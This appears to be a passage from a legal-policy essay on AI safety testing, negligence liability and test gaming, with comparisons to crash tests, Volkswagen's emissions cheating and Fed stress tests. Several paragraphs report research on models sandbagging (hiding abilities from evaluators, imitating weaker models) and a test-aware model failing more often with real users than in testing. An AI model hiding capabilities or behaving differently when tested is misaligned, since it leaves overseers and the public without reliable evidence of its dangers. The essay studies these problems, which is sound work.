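Warnings can also come after release. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. According to extracts from the complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Automated systems raise false alarms, so overruling a flag isn't careless in itself. If the allegations are true, a court would want to know what the employee read and why it seemed harmless, which a good test score before release wouldn't show.

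### Whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. A model that breaks into a test computer can do at least that much, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right prompts, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell which.

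In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

This limit differs from the 1.05% in the refusal test, which is an upper limit on how often the model fails under fixed conditions. No statistical formula can limit what the model might do with tools or prompts that nobody has tried.

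A model might also hide what it can do. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no behavioural test can reveal the difference. So anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model isn't hiding it. The proof doesn't show that any current model could work out such an imitation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), further training brought out abilities that models had learned to hide, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing.

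Luca Righetti draws nearly the opposite lesson, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). He thinks a model that can't complete a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A model's inability to complete the test is reassuring if the test is much easier than the real attack and the testers tried hard, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can know they tried hard enough.

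The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that negligence law requires a developer to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, not to prove that its model can't cause harm. For misuse, that means testers should draw out at least as much of the model's harmful ability as likely attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, for example if the testers have a version without refusals that the public never gets. They think that current tests fall short, and the testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The reply is also weaker for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester discovered.

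Kaur suggests measuring effort by trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the testers detect the danger in 90% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 10% of acceptable ones. If they find nothing in a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, so a judge who initially put the probability of danger at 50% should now put it at 10%. If they instead raised false alarms for 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would cut the odds by only a third.

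Laboratories often have suitable models for this check, but Kaur found that they almost never report the detection rate. That rate would overstate the test's ability to detect the new model's capabilities if the new model hid its ability and the known one didn't.

A court should judge the testers' effort by what they could have known at the time, so the jump from 5% to 71% doesn't show that the first group was careless. But once the higher score was public, a developer had much less excuse for relying on a low hacking score without trying similar tools.

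### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods. The table applies the three assumptions for existing models to the refusal test.

| Assumption | What the developer would have to declare | What could justify it |
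|---|---|---|
| The test covers the relevant threats | The prompts include every serious kind of harmful request that users will make | Records of attempted misuse, and a review by experts in each threat |
| The test is a good substitute for the real danger | A model that refuses these prompts will refuse similar requests | Results on fresh prompts and in monitored use |
| The testers tried hard enough | Users give up after one refusal | Evidence of what users do, which would probably contradict it |

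Writing down the last assumption would expose the test's main weakness before anyone was hurt. Developers that use today's tests to predict the dangers of future models have to make further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does.

Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They also think many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present, so their rule could stop all work on the most advanced models. A regulator could require developers to declare their assumptions without imposing the automatic halt. The declaration would still give a court a dated record of what the developer relied on when it released the model.

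### When a failed test shows a lack of care

A narrow failure doesn't show that the model is over the limit, let alone that its developer was careless. With 1,000 prompts, it takes at least 16 harmful answers to show at 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1%. With 5 to 15 harmful answers, the test can't establish at that level of confidence whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

A plaintiff's lawyer may prefer to show the jury a single appalling answer, which proves that the model can give such an answer but not that it often does. In Kaur's analysis, one harmful answer in 520 prompts supports a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average.

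The developer's response usually says more about its care than the score does. Suppose the model gives 12 harmful answers and fails.

| What the developer does next | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Releases the model unchanged and records no reason | Lack of care |
| Trains the model on the 12 prompts and repeats the same test | Lack of care, unless it also tests fresh prompts |
| Asks independent reviewers to check the grading of all 1,000 answers | Care, if it accepts corrections in both directions |
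| Limits access to vetted users while it fixes the fault | Care, if those users are unlikely to cause the harm |
| Improves refusals in general and tests 1,000 fresh prompts | Care, if the new result is good enough |

If the last developer gets three harmful answers on the fresh prompts, the upper bound is about 0.77%. A stricter 97.5% bound, which accounts for the developer's two chances to pass, is 0.87%. The model is convincingly below the limit, and the first failure is now evidence that the testing worked.

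OpenAI described a similar response in July 2026. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It says it paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. If this is accurate, the gap in the original tests did less damage because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring it.

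A bad result on a dangerous-capability test means that the model has the dangerous skill, and a careful developer should find this out before release. A developer would fail to take reasonable care if it released the model without the safeguards that such a skill requires, or if it ran an available test only after release.

Releasing a model after a failed test can occasionally be reasonable, for example if the remaining harm is minor and a fix might delay a useful product by months. The failure must also relate to the injury. If all 12 harmful answers concerned fraud, they would be weak evidence against a developer whose model later explained how to build a bomb.

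## What happens when tests carry legal consequences

When a test decides whether a company can sell a product or how much it must pay, the company has more reason to pass and sometimes less reason to look for faults that the test misses. Few AI tests have had such consequences for long enough to study the effects, but tests of cars and banks have.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that car insurers fund, crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. It can't keep a car off the market, but carmakers advertise good ratings and compete for its awards. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. By 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly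 three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

The barrier always struck the driver's side, because every car has a driver. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Provisional passenger-side rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
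| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The difference was 10 inches in the Rogue. The Forester and CX-5 also crumpled more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had strengthened the metal only around the driver. An inspector would have missed the difference in these two cars because both sides looked the same even with the bumper covers off.

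IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so those that did were not cheating, and their changes made drivers safer.

IIHS also ran an older crash test, which involves 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of a CR-V and a RAV4, and both did well. Makers sell many of the same designs in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the older test on that side, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test. This is a good argument for having several independent AI evaluators with different test items.

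IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top 2018 award. Five of the next seven small SUVs it tested earned a good rating (FenderBender, *IIHS rates five small SUVs good*, 2018). Of the other two, the Mitsubishi Outlander Sport was rated marginal and the Ford Escape poor (AutoGuide, *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test*, 2018). The two rounds tested different models, so they don't measure how much any one car improved.

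A developer that trains its model to refuse only the kinds of request in a test is like a carmaker that strengthens only the side a crash test hits. However, a carmaker can't pass the driver-side test without protecting drivers, so IIHS can safely publish the whole procedure, whereas a developer can train on the 1,000 published refusal prompts and protect almost nobody. The gap was also easier for IIHS to find, because a car has only one other front corner, while nobody can list every way to ask for something harmful.

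### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

US regulators tested exhaust by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this procedure and reduced pollution only during the test.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure emissions from two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary roads. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in a Californian laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

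In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 American cars that turned on full emissions controls only during tests. On the road, according to the agency, the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

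Europe responded with an on-road test, which applied to new models from September 2017 and at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

The comparison with Volkswagen holds for AI models that recognise tests. The test-aware model in an earlier example failed two and a half times as often with real users as in the test. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised tests, so prosecutors could charge the company with fraud. An AI model may learn to do this without anybody intending it, and negligence fits that case better if the developer saw signs of the problem and didn't investigate.

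Outsiders are also less likely to catch an AI developer gaming a test than a carmaker doing the same. A university can measure a car's exhaust on a public road, but usually only the developer can see how its model answers real users.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regularly estimates how much money large banks would lose in an imaginary severe recession. Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital each bank needs, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The main formula, as Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, describe it, is:

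Buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The ratios and dividends are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and its dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. If the bank rearranges its investments so that the Fed's model projects a fall of only 2.5 points, it frees $5 billion, even if it is no safer.

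For years the Fed described its stress-test models only broadly, partly to keep banks from gaming the tests. It released more detail in 2019 but acknowledged that full transparency had costs (Federal Reserve, 2019). In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models in full, including their equations and coefficients. Under the proposal, the public could comment every year on the hypothetical recession used in the tests, and on any model change that might move one bank's capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1.

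Aiken and colleagues, who are Fed staff, expected disclosure to make the test fairer, bring in corrections from academics and help banks plan. Kupiec complains in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the models are accurate. Guynn would allow secrecy only to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm such as a financial panic, or to encourage firms to share proprietary information.

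Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will buy assets whose risks the models underestimate and adopt temporary hedges that would be unrealistic in an actual crisis. He also expects banks to object only to the parts of the models that raise their requirements, so each round of comments would weaken the test. The Fed can't take back the published details if disclosure turns out badly.

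Barr calculated that three of the revised models would raise projected capital by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff expected a revised model of bank revenue to offset most of this, so that the whole package would leave requirements about the same. Barr doubted the offset would last. He also complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but included no estimate of how much, so neither side had a figure for the main drawback.

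Under the proposal, the Fed would test each bank's balance sheet as it stood on 30 September and publish the draft recession scenario around 15 October, so a bank couldn't game the test by rearranging its investments after seeing the scenario. But the proposal also limits how the scenarios can vary, which makes next year's easier to guess.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. Barr dissented again, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that the decision froze the buffers at outdated levels. In June the largest banks' capital fell less in the test than in any year since 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). This may reflect an easier test rather than gaming, since Barr had already called the proposed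 2026 scenario mild by past standards.

The Fed adopted the stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years. Banking groups had sued in December 2024 for more openness, and told the court on 3 December 2026 that they were dropping the case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

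Some critics would stop using stress tests to set banks' capital requirements. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr wanted to set capital levels separately. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, would use the tests to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' assumptions. An AI regulator could do the same with a test that developers have learned to pass, but it would then need another basis for blocking a release.

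### When secrecy works and when it doesn't

Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse the Fed's choice mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. It knows what the risky one would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. If the risky investment fails the test, the bank has to give it up and bear a cost.

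If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank makes every risky investment that will pass, including those it knows are bad for society. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to weigh the chance of failing. Let P be the chance of passing, u the bank's gain if it passes, and c its cost if it fails. The bank invests when:

P × u > (1 − P) × c, or P > c / (u + c)

Suppose two banks would each gain $10 million from any risky investment that passes a test. Failure would cost the cautious bank $30 million, so it invests only if the chance of passing is above 75%. Failure would cost the reckless bank just $5 million, so it invests if the chance is above 33%. Each bank has one good investment, worth $10 million to society, and one bad one that would cost society $25 million. A hard test passes 60% of good investments and 10% of bad ones. An easy test passes 80% of good investments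 and 40% of bad ones. The table gives the expected value to society in millions of dollars.

| Policy | Cautious bank | Reckless bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, hard test | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Secret, easy test | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Disclosed, hard test | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Disclosed, easy test | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Secret, easy for the cautious bank and hard for the reckless one | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The hard secret test deters the cautious bank from a good investment, and the easy one lets the reckless bank make a bad one. Secrecy works best if the regulator can set a different pass mark for each bank. If it must use the same pass mark for all of them, disclosure does slightly better here, and Leitner and Williams prove that disclosure is then better whenever banks differ enough.

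Leitner and Williams (2020) also find that partial disclosure can work better than both, for example when the regulator reveals only whether its estimate is above some level. They recommend combining this with a hard test when the bank has a strong appetite for risk. In a summary of the research, Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), they warn that too many banks may buy the sample portfolios that the Fed uses to illustrate its models. Developers could likewise train on the style of an evaluator's sample prompts.

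AI developers also differ in how much a failure would hurt them. A start-up that couldn't survive a failed test might hold back a useful model, while a large company could retrain its model and try again. The analysis is weaker for AI because it assumes that the bank knows the true risk. Secrecy makes a bank act on that knowledge, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do. An AI regulator can also publish the design and pass mark of a refusal test and still write new prompts each year, an option the Fed largely lacks.

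### How test results reach a plaintiff

Legal consequences can discourage a company from testing at all, because the results may help somebody sue it. In the US, the person suing can get those results through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath.

If the judge doesn't dismiss the complaint, the case usually moves to discovery. Under the federal rules, each side can then ask for anything that is relevant, isn't privileged and is worth the cost of producing. The bystander injured by the home-made bomb could ask for every refusal test the developer ran, the transcripts, and messages about them, such as the engineer's email. The judge can stop the bystander's lawyers from publishing trade secrets or dangerous prompts, but the lawyers can still use this material in the case.

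A company may have to disclose test results in a lawsuit even if it sent them to its lawyer. Privilege covers the company's request for legal advice but not the underlying facts. Documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit get some protection, though courts look at why the company actually wrote them. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court made Capital One hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without a lawsuit. Routine tests before an AI model's release would be even harder to protect.

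Fear of discovery also changes what employees write. In a 2008 presentation, General Motors told staff to avoid dozens of words in safety documents. They were to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of using the word "defect". The presentation became public in 2014, when regulators penalised the company for its slow recall of faulty ignition switches. An AI developer whose staff write this way may not recognise a serious warning.

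### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Negligence covers what a developer should have known, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. The claim was for failure to warn, but the same reasoning applies to negligence. Ignorance can still help a developer, because it is much harder for a plaintiff to prove what a missing test would have found than to cite an actual test result.

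Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a fault that would cause $20 million in injuries. A test costs $100,000 and would certainly find the fault, and fixing it would cost $8 million, mostly through delay. If the developer never tested, the victims have a 30% chance of winning in court. If it knew of the fault and did nothing, they have a 90% chance, and the jury adds $40 million in punitive damages. The table shows the developer's expected cost under three rules. In the last column, courts usually treat skipping the test as careless, so the victims of an untested model have an 80% chance of winning.

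| Developer's choice | Plaintiffs can see the results | Results are privileged | Plaintiffs can see them, and skipping the test is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $300,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Tests and fixes any fault | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Tests and ignores any fault | $2.8 million | $400,000 | $2.8 million |

Testing and fixing the model costs $500,000 and prevents $1 million of expected injuries, so society is better off if the developer does both. But under the first rule, the developer saves money by not testing. Privilege doesn't change that, and it makes ignoring a known fault much cheaper. Only the third rule gives the developer a financial reason to test and fix, and only if victims of an untested model would win more than half the time.

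Real companies also have customers, insurers and their reputations to consider, so they won't be as easily deterred from testing as this one. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor wanted the minutes of his ship's safety meetings. The appeals court refused to treat routine safety reviews as privileged, partly because companies already have good reasons to do them, such as avoiding lawsuits.

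### What happened with environmental self-audits

The best evidence on whether legal protection encourages companies to examine themselves comes from pollution law. Starting in 1993, more than 20 US states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court or waived penalties for violations that a company found and reported. The EPA opposed these laws. Its 1995 policy reduces fines for companies that promptly disclose and fix a violation, but doesn't keep the audit secret.

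*State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies*, a 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures, surveyed industrial facilities and found little sign that the state laws led to more auditing. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them or if they had immunity for what they reported.

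Companies can disclose more problems without revealing their worst ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions.

None of these studies was an experiment, and states that passed audit laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected auditing. Polluters also usually know which limits they must meet, whereas an AI developer may be looking for a danger that no law covers. Still, the studies give little reason to think that privilege alone would lead to much more safety testing. Immunity seems to have more effect on what companies report, particularly when regulators are also inspecting them.

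### Remedies and what they cost

A legislature could create a narrow privilege for AI testing that protects the recommendations staff make after a test but leaves the scores and transcripts open to discovery. A 2005 US statute does something similar for hospitals. It protects the safety reports they send to approved organisations, while patients can still get their medical records. A privilege for AI tests could also lapse if the developer didn't fix a serious fault within, say, 60 days. Even this narrow privilege could deprive victims of useful evidence, because an engineer's frank recommendation may be the best evidence they have.

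Confidential reporting gives the information to someone who can act on it, but not to plaintiffs. Pilots have reported mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The system works partly because NASA doesn't enforce the rules. Developers already send California confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, but the public can't see whether the state acts on them. If the law also barred plaintiffs from getting the developer's own copies, confidential reporting would have the same drawback as privilege.

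When testing is mandatory, developers can't avoid learning about faults by choosing not to test. Every developer has a record of test results, so a careful one is no longer at a disadvantage for having one. But the expense is hardest on small companies, and the government has to specify a test that developers can't easily game. A required test might also lead a developer to stop running its own more thorough tests, since those would still create evidence against it. Courts could counter this by treating a developer that found and fixed extra faults as more careful than one that ran only the required test.

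### When a standard becomes the most anyone does

Barr fears that banks will neglect their own risk management and hold less capital above the minimum once they can predict the Fed's test. The SUV makers that strengthened only the driver's side met the standard and did no more. If a legislature made 1% on the refusal test the legal limit, developers might well train their models to that level and then work on other things.

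One answer is to revise the standard. When IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that all 20 small SUVs in a later round had good ratings in the original test, but only one earned a good rating in a new version that uses a heavier barrier at a higher speed. The original test had measured real progress, but it no longer distinguished between models.

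The Fed's experience shows the drawback of making revision too formal. If a regulator has to publish and defend every material change first, the test may fall behind the products, but developers can't plan if the test can change overnight. An expiry date is a compromise. For example, a refusal standard might lose its legal effect after two years unless the regulator renews or replaces it, with a faster procedure for faulty prompts. But the standard could then lapse with nothing to replace it, perhaps because legislators are deadlocked or developers have lobbied for delay. The old limit could stay in force as a minimum in the meantime, though meeting it wouldn't count as evidence that a developer took care.

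Courts can also demand more than the standard, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, but only if legislators leave them free to do so. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the company had been negligent in not fitting an airbag. Federal rules at the time let makers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints. The Supreme Court blocked her claim five to four, because regulators had wanted a mix of devices and a duty to fit airbags would have defeated that aim.

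*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) concerned rules that let carmakers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in some rear seats. A passenger who had only a lap belt died in a crash, and the Court unanimously let the family sue. This time the regulators had no strong reason to preserve the choice. They had allowed it mainly because they thought requiring shoulder belts in those seats wouldn't be worth the cost.

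A federal AI standard could lead to the same dispute. If Congress let developers choose between two kinds of refusal test, a developer that had run the weaker one would cite *Geier* and an injured user would cite *Williamson*. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that the standard is a minimum and that meeting it doesn't block a negligence claim. Developers would then be less certain about what is enough but would have a reason to keep testing after they passed.
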